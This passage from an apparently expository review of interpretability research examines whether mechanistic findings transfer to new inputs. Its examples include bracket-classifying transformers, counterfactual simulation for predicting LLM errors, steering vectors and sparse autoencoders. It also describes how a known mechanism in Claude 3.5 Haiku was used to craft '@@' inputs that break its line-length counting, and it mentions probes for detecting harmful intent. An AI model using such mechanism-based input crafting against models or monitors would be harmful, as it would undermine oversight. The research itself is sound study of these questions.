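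The earlier evidence for position was sound for short lists, which have hardly any middle.

Li, Tan and colleagues then applied their grouping method to lists of ten items like "John fills a cup with beer". The method joined only 24 per cent of all pairs of inputs. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three items and the last one, and the remaining questions were mostly about the six items in between. The method found the known boundary without using the items' positions to form the groups.

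The positional explanation had an IIA of 90 per cent on unseen inputs chosen by a classifier that used only the position, and 98 per cent on those chosen by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features. Position may therefore be only an approximate guide to where the explanation works. The score can also rise because a classifier selects fewer inputs, so it needs to be read together with the number selected.

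### A misleading group in factual recall

The results for factual recall are harder to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that stores the language spoken in a city. Swapping it between San Francisco and Paris should exchange English and French but leave answers about the cities' continents or time zones unchanged. The search rewarded both properties, but the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on unseen examples was only 14.3 per cent.

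Grouping the cities revealed one set that was mostly English-speaking and another that was Spanish-speaking, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 98 per cent. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

However, the same groups could appear if the swap had no effect. When both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is still English, so an inactive subspace passes the test. The high scores within each group therefore do not show that the subspace stores even English and Spanish. Only swaps between languages that correctly change the answer could provide evidence for that.

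### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether internal patterns on familiar inputs can predict a model's behaviour on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules:

- **Counting:** a string is "true" if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
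- **Nesting:** a string is "true" if the numbers are equal and no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it or at it.

| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training data |
|)) | No | No | Training data |
|)( | Yes | No | New test data |

Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both tests, so a model could answer perfectly by counting brackets or by checking nesting. The new strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, so a model that counts calls them all "true" and one that checks nesting calls them all "false".

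The models had one to three layers and varied in the number of attention heads, the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Some used weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely on 1,000 new ones. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every new string, while only three did so for the nesting rule. In all, 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90 per cent of the new strings. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could shift the share of new strings on which a model followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

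### A leftover rule

Eighteen models followed a third rule on the new strings. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" if it was a closing one.

These models cannot have used this rule on familiar strings. It gives the right answer for every "true" string but for only half of the "false" ones, so its accuracy would be about 75 per cent. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that was useful early in training and the model later learned to suppress. On their account, the model suppresses this circuit only on inputs like those in training, so the circuit can still determine the answer on others.

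All eighteen models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay tends to remove connections that a model no longer needs. Many other one-layer models seemed to use the first bracket at one stage before they switched to counting. These observations fit the hypothesis, but they concern the models' answers. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would need to find the circuit inside a model and show that removing it changes the answers to new strings.

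If the hypothesis is right, the circuit is a trained counterpart of the brake h2 in the two-unit network.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues next examined the attention heads at the end-of-string token, where the models produce their answers. They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening brackets. In the string `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation.

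Some heads consistently gave more attention to violations than to other brackets, or the reverse. If a head did this on at least 80 per cent of strings with both kinds of bracket, they classified it as hierarchical. There were two main types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always pay more attention to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** pay more attention to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other brackets if it is not.

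A hierarchical head on familiar strings was a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule on new ones. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 per cent followed the rule on most new strings. However, only 68 per cent of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had set aside. They scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how well the method ranks nesting models above the others (0.5 means guessing).

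| Information used | Training settings already represented | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, knowing how a model had been trained was more useful for predicting its behaviour on new strings than examining its internal patterns. The internal patterns were more useful only for a new combination of settings, and even then they were less reliable than before. Fitting the attention statistics also required other models whose behaviour on new strings was already known.

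### Heads that switch role

All the new strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their last bracket is never a violation. Sign-matching heads should therefore attend to the non-violations, but 25 per cent of the heads classified as sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended more to violations on the new ones. None of the violation-detecting heads switched to attending more to non-violations.

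The training data help explain why a switch was possible. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so training did not determine what these heads should do with a string that had equal numbers but contained violations.

### Removing the patterns

To test what the attention patterns do, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) showed that a transformer can recognise nesting even with uniform attention like this.

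The effect depended on the type of head a model had. Models with violation-detecting heads became less likely to follow the nesting rule, as one would expect if these heads support it, but models with sign-matching heads became more likely to follow it. Sign-matching heads interfered with the nesting rule, even though their presence was a sign that a model followed it. The same trend appeared when Li, Kaufmann and colleagues flattened one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

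This reversal appears when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings, but when they are classified on familiar strings, as in the prediction test, ablation tends to reduce nesting for both types. Some heads change type between the two sets of strings, which may account for part of the difference. The experiment therefore does not show that the same group of heads both predicts nesting from familiar inputs and suppresses it on new ones.

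Weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-bracket rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that they may be by-products of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, a head can follow the violations only if the model has already computed where they are. This would explain how a head that interferes with nesting can still be evidence that the model represents nesting.

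Flattening all attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had substantial effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, so an ablation's effect on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on new ones. The correlation may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings were so small.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings, as in the self-repair described earlier, but become unreliable on new ones. A related explanation is that a model that loses its ability to check nesting can still get the right answer on familiar strings by counting. The two rules give different answers on new strings, so there the loss affects its output.

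Simplified versions of a model can fail in a similar way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types. They reduced the keys and queries in the second layer to as few as four dimensions. On familiar structures, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which kept only the strongest attention link, did slightly better than the original on strings with deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore make the original look less or more capable than it is.

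### Forming questions in English

A later version of the study by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues adds 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, since the two were the same word in the training sentences.

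The two rules produce different questions from the sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All the models were perfectly accurate on familiar sentences but differed on new ones.

In 59 of the 79 models, an early attention head reliably attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76 per cent of these 59 models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, modestly more than the roughly 67 per cent that the reported figures imply for all 79. Removing the heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and had no effect on familiar ones. The heads therefore had some predictive value but no measurable causal role. The reversal found with brackets did not occur here,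 so Li, Kaufmann and colleagues present the bracket result as proof that such a reversal can happen, not as a general pattern.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues defend an instrumentalist view of interpretability. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists hold that theories need only make good predictions, while realists want them to describe reality. On the instrumentalist view, an attention pattern is useful if it predicts which rule a model will follow, even if the pattern does not produce the behaviour. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, also challenged the idea that explanations of model behaviour must rest on interventions.

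They point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Experiments can also mislead. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unintentionally select cells in which that response is defective.

Supporters of the causal view reply that interventions provide stronger evidence than observation alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes this position on causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* found that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors of whether a model's answers were correct.

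The two views are compatible if they concern different uses. A correlation may be enough to decide which of several models needs further testing, but changing a model requires knowing what causes its behaviour. Dyeing someone's hair red would not change how painkillers affect them, and a developer who strengthened sign-matching heads to encourage nesting might even make the model worse at nesting.

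A correlation across models can also weaken outside the set of models studied. The hierarchical heads were a less reliable sign of nesting in models with new training settings. Using such a sign therefore requires considering how similar both the new model and the new inputs are to those already studied.

In the bracket models, removing sign-matching heads changed the output, so the output depended on them, though the effect was the opposite of what their correlation with nesting suggests. Only the predictive heads in the question-forming models had no measurable effect.

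### The limits of toy tasks

Researchers can check an explanation on artificial tasks because they know what the rival rules predict. They can also use these tasks to test the scores used to judge explanations. In controlled experiments, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that ranking circuits by faithfulness alone can put a worse circuit above a better one.

Researchers usually do not know the possible rules for a language model in everyday use. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had hundreds of similar models and chose test strings that separated two rules, but some models still followed a rule that the task was not designed to test. They acknowledge that single attention heads may matter less in larger models and that useful patterns are harder to identify when nobody knows the possible rules. Li, Tan and colleagues note that their method needs a specified task and a proposed explanation,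 and that they mostly tested explanations with one variable.

Mechanisms can also change with the input outside toy networks, as the long lists showed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research in which the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John failed systematically on some harmless inputs, and evidence that the circuits found for individual prompts fall into several families.

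There is less evidence that internal patterns help predict the behaviour of large models. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested whether AI agents could predict how changes to a prompt would alter a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

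## Transfer tests in language models

A transfer test checks whether a finding about a model's internal states on one set of inputs still holds on another. Results for pretrained language models are mixed so far. Variables that researchers located using ordinary questions have helped predict which unusual questions a model would get wrong. But other directions and features that worked on familiar prompts weakened or stopped responding on new ones.

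### Predicting wrong answers on altered questions

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran a large transfer test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed a simple causal model with one or two intermediate variables.

| Task | What the language model has to do | Intermediate variable |
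|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence like the one about Mary and John | Whether the answer is the first or the second name |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | The position of the chosen option |
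| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse |

They then made two altered versions of each task by changing something that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording. The model's accuracy fell on all ten versions. The largest drop was from 98 to 71 per cent, for a reworded version of the name task, and the smallest was from 97 to 96 per cent, for longer Harry Potter passages.

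Huang and colleagues aimed to predict from the model's internal states which of its answers were wrong. They scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how well the method ranks correct answers above wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

### Counterfactual simulation

The method that worked best, counterfactual simulation, assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if the model reached it through the mechanism behind its known correct answers. For questions about countries, it works as follows:

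1. Use distributed alignment search to find a subspace that carries the country on familiar questions. Swapping this subspace between a question about Osaka and one about Lyon should exchange "Japan" and "France".
2. Run the model on a new question, such as one about Cusco. Record its answer, say "Peru", and the values in the subspace.
3. Insert those values into runs on k familiar questions about other cities, and leave everything else in those runs unchanged.
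4. Count how often the model now answers "Peru".

The score is the share of successful swaps:

score = (1/k) · Σᵢ [answer after swap i = predicted answer]

A score near 1 means the country variable carries the new answer into many other contexts. If the score is low, the model probably reached "Peru" in some other way, so the method predicts a mistake.

The name task needs one change because its variable stores a position instead of a name. If the answer to the new sentence is its second name, each swap should make the model give the second name in the familiar sentence.

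Counterfactual simulation needs neither the correct answer to the new question nor examples of wrong answers, but it takes about k times as many forward passes as answering the question. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

The method can miss mistakes that pass through the usual mechanism. If a model had learned that Cusco is in Bolivia, its country variable might carry "Bolivia" into other questions as reliably as it would carry the correct country.

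### Value probing

Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. After finding the subspace, researchers train a linear classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value, such as one of 158 countries, from the activations there. For a new question, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If the activations lie between the usual regions for Japan and China, for example, this probability should be low, and researchers predict that the model will make a mistake.

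Huang and colleagues also hoped for low scores when activations fall outside all the usual regions. But a linear classifier often becomes more certain as activations move further from its decision boundaries, even if those activations resemble nothing in its training data. This may help explain why value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation. For instance, value probing reached only 0.611 when the names were Chinese instead of American.

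### How well the predictions transferred

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two established ones, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score uses the probabilities of the model's own output tokens. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers. The table gives results for one altered version of each task. Of the confidence scores tested, it includes only the best.

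| Task and change | Accuracy before and after | Confidence score | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese prompt | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
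| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on 8 of the 10 changes. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

Confidence scores were less consistent. The score based on the answer tokens reached 0.931 on longer Harry Potter passages but only 0.491 on the reworded request, which is no better than guessing.

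The gap also widened as questions became harder for the model. In one experiment, the prompt for the country task included two solved examples, both about cities in the same country. The model answered 89 per cent of questions correctly when that country was Vietnam and 72 per cent when it was Suriname. The AUROC of one confidence score fell from 0.903 with Vietnam to 0.693 with Suriname, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

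In the price task, correctness probes initially scored 0.955 both at the last prompt token and in the causal variables. After the currency symbol changed, they fell to 0.627 and 0.693 respectively, so finding the causal variables was not enough to keep the predictions reliable. Counterfactual simulation, which uses the same variables but also checks whether their values still have the usual effect, fell only from 0.907 to 0.856.

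### What limits these predictions

Huang and colleagues deliberately kept the changes mild. They wanted to disturb the model without changing the task, so they defined "out-of-distribution" relative to the mechanism, not the training data. They also excluded answers that did not fit the task, which were less than 10 per cent of the total. Jailbreaks can depart much further from ordinary prompts than these changes did.

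The method also depends on knowing part of the mechanism. MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their multiple-choice format. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation reached 0.785, slightly below the simple confidence score's 0.810. On questions with the misleading extra option, it was ahead by only 0.04.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was an imperfect guide to how well a subspace would predict the model's mistakes. On familiar questions, subspaces with a higher IIA usually predicted mistakes better, but this relation no longer held as the IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers passed nearly every swap but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the variables in these subspaces easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model may identify a city correctly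 and then retrieve the wrong country. They suggest choosing the subspace that predicts correctness better when two have a similar IIA.

The AUROC also doesn't measure what share of flags would be false alarms in use. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model broke the reworded Harry Potter instruction only 8 per cent of the time. If a method caught 80 per cent of wrong answers and also flagged 20 per cent of right ones, then among 1,000 answers at that rate it would flag 64 of the 80 wrong ones and 184 of the 920 right ones. About three in four flags would be false alarms.

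### Misleading a model that counts characters

Researchers can also use a known mechanism to construct inputs on which a model fails. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. People can see how much room remains on a line, but a language model receives only tokens. According to their analysis, Haiku solves the problem in three steps:

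1. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain.
3. The model predicts a line break if the next word is too long for the remaining space.

The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in the residual stream. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Removing this subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the stored count with other values changed whether the model broke the line.

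Gurnee and colleagues then tested the counting heads on a wider range of text. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. These characters are common in git diffs, which list changes to code, and where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than a line break. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the same heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

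To check that this was not just a reaction to nonsense, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs disrupted the prediction strongly, and most of these looked like code. The disruption tended to be larger when the counting heads attended more to the inserted pair.

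In this mechanism, "@@" is like a large x2 in the two-unit network. To find it, Gurnee and colleagues had to observe the heads on text that included code, rather than only read the weights. Someone who tested the same heads only on prose could have described counting in prose accurately and had no reason to suspect that "@@" would affect the heads.

The curve may not be unique to Haiku, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar one in Llama-3.1-8B. An ideal helix fitted the Llama curve with an R² of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

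### Steering vectors that work in reverse

Steering vectors change a model's behaviour instead of predicting it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested them on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, many of them about traits such as a willingness to accept correction. They calculated each vector as

v = average of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

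Here a(x, y₊) is the activation when question x is followed by the answer that shows the trait, and a(x, y₋) is the activation with the other answer. To steer the model, they added λv to the last token's activations, where λ sets the strength. They measured steerability, which is how steeply the model's preference for the trait rises as λ increases from −1.5 to 1.5.

On several sets of questions, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, even though they were of the same kind as those used to calculate the vector. An average over all the questions can hide such reversals.

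Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. For example, steering worked better on some sets when the answer showing the trait was option A, and on others when it was option B. This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they calculated the vectors.

They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, though on average less well. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.891 for a Llama 2 model and 0.694 for a Qwen model. These correlations compare whole sets of questions, so they do not show whether the effect on each question stayed the same.

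The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who often want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

Tan and colleagues see a connection between reliable transfer and the hypothesis that models store concepts along fixed directions. Any smooth function looks almost straight over a short enough distance, so successful steering on familiar inputs is evidence only that the model behaves linearly near those inputs. Reliable transfer requires the same direction to work much further from them.

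*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that a steering vector will be unreliable in the activations used to build it. One measure is how well the individual differences a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) agree with their average. Suppose the differences for two questions are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. The study found that steering was more reliable when agreement was high and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate groups. Developers can check both before they use a vector, but the results describe only the inputs they checked.

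Steering can also transfer too broadly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for several kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering along any of them had much the same effect across datasets. Stronger steering made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

### Features that depend on the training text

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features without specifying a concept beforehand. The features an autoencoder finds depend on its training text.

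*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows, in a small Qwen chat model, that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. An autoencoder trained on general web text could not express the model's refusal direction as a combination of a few interpretable features, and its feature most closely related to refusal was worse for steering than the direction itself. An autoencoder trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had better features for steering. Both autoencoders analysed the same model, so the first result was not evidence that the model lacked a concept of refusal.

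Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder features help classifiers in difficult conditions. They collected 113 classification tasks and trained two kinds of probe on activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B, one using autoencoder features and the other an ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on changed inputs, such as translations or names of cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better on the changed inputs.

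In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, automatically described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active for the English phrase and inactive for the French one. Its description was right for the English texts but misleading because it didn't mention that limit.

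Removing the irrelevant features that the probes relied on raised the AUROC by only 0.024 in the living-room task and 0.052 in a task about logical entailment. These gains were much smaller than the drop on the changed inputs, so the probes seem to have failed mainly because even the relevant features did not transfer.

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in a safety application. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes on the raw activations worked very well, needed little compute and outperformed autoencoders. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

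The results for a more abstract concept are less clear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether a model recognises that a question can be answered. Probes on the residual stream did better than autoencoder features on questions from the same domain. The features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

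Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most negative results about sparse autoencoders concern concepts that researchers already knew how to name. They think autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts. A feature that works only in English could still suggest a good hypothesis, which researchers could then test in French.

### When activations move away from the dictionary

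Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation of such failures in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. On any set of inputs, a model's activations vary mainly within a certain subspace. If new inputs shift the activations into a different subspace, the autoencoder's old dictionary (its list of feature directions) describes them less well.

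Lim and colleagues measure this mismatch as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π is a matrix that projects activations onto a subspace, and the bars measure the overall size of the difference. They call Δ the faithfulness gap.

Suppose all familiar activations lie along one direction, which the dictionary covers perfectly. If the new activations lie along a direction 30 degrees away, the dictionary misses 25 per cent of their squared length (sin² 30°). At 60 degrees, it misses 75 per cent. Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this loss for any number of dimensions, and both grow with the square of Δ.

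Their remedy rotates the dictionary into the new subspace with as little change as possible, then adjusts the directions to fit the new activations. It needs activations from the new inputs but no labels. In their experiments, the adjusted dictionary matched or outperformed full retraining on the new inputs, measured by how strongly the features affected the model's output.

The method changes the direction each feature represents, but not which features are active. A living-room feature that is inactive on French text would therefore stay inactive after the adjustment. Lim and colleagues also warn that a feature may change in meaning or causal effect even if it is active on the same inputs as before. Because the method needs a sample of the new inputs, developers cannot use it to prepare a dictionary for inputs they have not foreseen.

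### Circuits and simplified models

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor details of the ablation greatly affect scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour.

The choice of ablation changed the apparent importance of h1 in the two-unit network, and it can also change a circuit's score. In the earlier example with x1 = 3, x2 is 0.5 in 90 per cent of cases and 3 in the rest. The proposed circuit is h1 alone, so the test replaces the brake h2.

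| Replacement for h2 | Average error of the circuit |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.3 |
| Its mean, 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Its value on a random input | 0.54 |

The circuit's measured error is more than three times as large under mean ablation as under zero ablation, although the network and inputs are the same.

Miller and colleagues describe sensitivity to the test method, although Joshi and colleagues cite their work as evidence that circuits can be brittle when the inputs change. Sensitivity to the method creates a separate difficulty for transfer tests, because a circuit's score may fall on new inputs partly because the replacement values came from the old ones.

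Simplified models can also diverge from the original on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues found this on a code-completion task as well as on the bracket strings described earlier.

### Why some findings transfer

No study has compared all these methods on the same model and the same changes, so any general explanation is tentative. The variety of inputs used to find a feature or mechanism is probably one factor. The web text contained too little relevant text to reveal the refusal features, and the description of the living-room feature was good only for English. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues discovered the effect of "@@" because they examined heads on code as well as prose.

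Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. In the same way, researchers cannot separate a model's representation of sentiment from its representation of topic if the two always change together in their data.

Testing whether a mechanism is active on each new input also seems to help. Counterfactual simulation does this by checking whether a variable still has its usual effect. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every prompt without such a check, so it can push the model in the wrong direction.

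A causal role does not guarantee transfer. Steering vectors change behaviour, but they can change it in the opposite direction to the one intended. Proof of a causal role is not always necessary either. Linear probes at Google DeepMind detected harmful intent well on new data, although probes provide only correlational evidence. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, however, the few features that transferred mostly had causal effects.

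Transfer may also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models have clearer mechanisms for tasks that are common in training and consistently done well. Huang and colleagues likewise selected prompts that the model usually answered correctly. Many safety failures are rare and inconsistent, so their mechanisms may be harder to find and less likely to transfer than those for breaking lines or naming countries.

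## Proofs and statistical bounds

Testing a finding on some inputs doesn't show that it holds for all of them. To show that, researchers must either check every input or find an argument that covers many inputs at once. Formal verification provides such arguments for specified regions of inputs. Statistical bounds work for much larger models, but they support a weaker claim about how often a finding fails on inputs from a given source.

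### Proving something about a range of inputs

Interval bounds are the simplest form of formal verification. Instead of running the network on one input, the researcher works out the range that each internal value can take over a whole region. For the two-unit network with x1 between 0 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 1, the steps are:

1. h1 = ReLU(x1) lies between 0 and 3.
2. x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 0, so h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1) is exactly 0.
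3. y = ReLU(h1 − 5·0) = h1.

This proves that, for infinitely many inputs, the output equals h1 and removing h2 does not change it. Step 2 does not depend on x1, so the conclusion also holds at x1 = 1,000, far outside the tested range.

If x2 can go up to 3, the same calculation gives a different result:

1. h1 still lies between 0 and 3.
2. h2 lies between 0 and 2.
3. h1 − 5·h2, the value before the last ReLU, lies between −10 and 3.

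The proof that h2 is irrelevant required h2 to be 0, so it no longer works. The bounds now establish only that the output lies between 0 and 3. A weaker claim is still provable for a region slightly larger than the original. If x2 is at most 1.1, then h2 is at most 0.1 and the output differs from h1 by at most 0.5.

### When a true claim is hard to prove

The proof for x2 up to 3 fails because the claim is false, for example at x1 = 3 and x2 = 3. But a proof can also fail when the claim is true. The earlier network with a backup computes m = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − m), and b is 0 on every input. For x between −3 and 3, m lies between 0 and 3. Interval arithmetic does not account for m's dependence on x, so it puts x − m between −6 and 3, and b between 0 and 3, which is too loose to prove that b is always 0.

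Better methods track how each value depends on the input and split the region into cases. Two cases are enough here. If x is at least 0, then m = x and x − m = 0. If x is negative, then m = 0 and x − m is negative. In both cases, b is 0. In a larger network, each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could require about 10¹⁵ cases.

Even this proof covers only runs without intervention. Setting m to zero when x = 3 still switches b on.

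An annual competition has compared verification tools since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. For example, a tool may have to prove that a handwritten-digit classifier gives the same answer for every image close to a given one. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines case splitting with bounds that track dependence on the input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

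A proof about a model may not hold for the program that runs it, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary of a property may therefore satisfy the property in the proof but violate it on a particular machine.

### Circuits with guarantees

Verification tools can also test whether a circuit matches the network it came from. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits C of a network N that satisfy

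|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z

where δ is a chosen tolerance and the components outside the circuit have fixed values. To prove this, they put a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and ask α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. In the two-unit network, h1 alone (with h2 fixed at 0) has a difference of 0 while x2 stays at or below 1. If x2 can reach 3, the difference can be as large as 3.

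A separate guarantee covers the choice of replacement value, which strongly affected the ablation results described earlier. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's on certain reference inputs when the removed components are set to any values they take on inputs in the region.

The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs, using small image classifiers:

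| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average circuit size, sampling and proof | Average time, sampling and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
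| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

The circuits with proofs never failed within their regions and were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere, even though each region contained only images within a small distance of given ones. The proofs cover infinitely many images in each region, but they don't cover nearly all other pictures of traffic signs.

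A proof that a circuit matches the network does not make the circuit unique, so the underdetermination described earlier remains.

### Proofs that use an explanation

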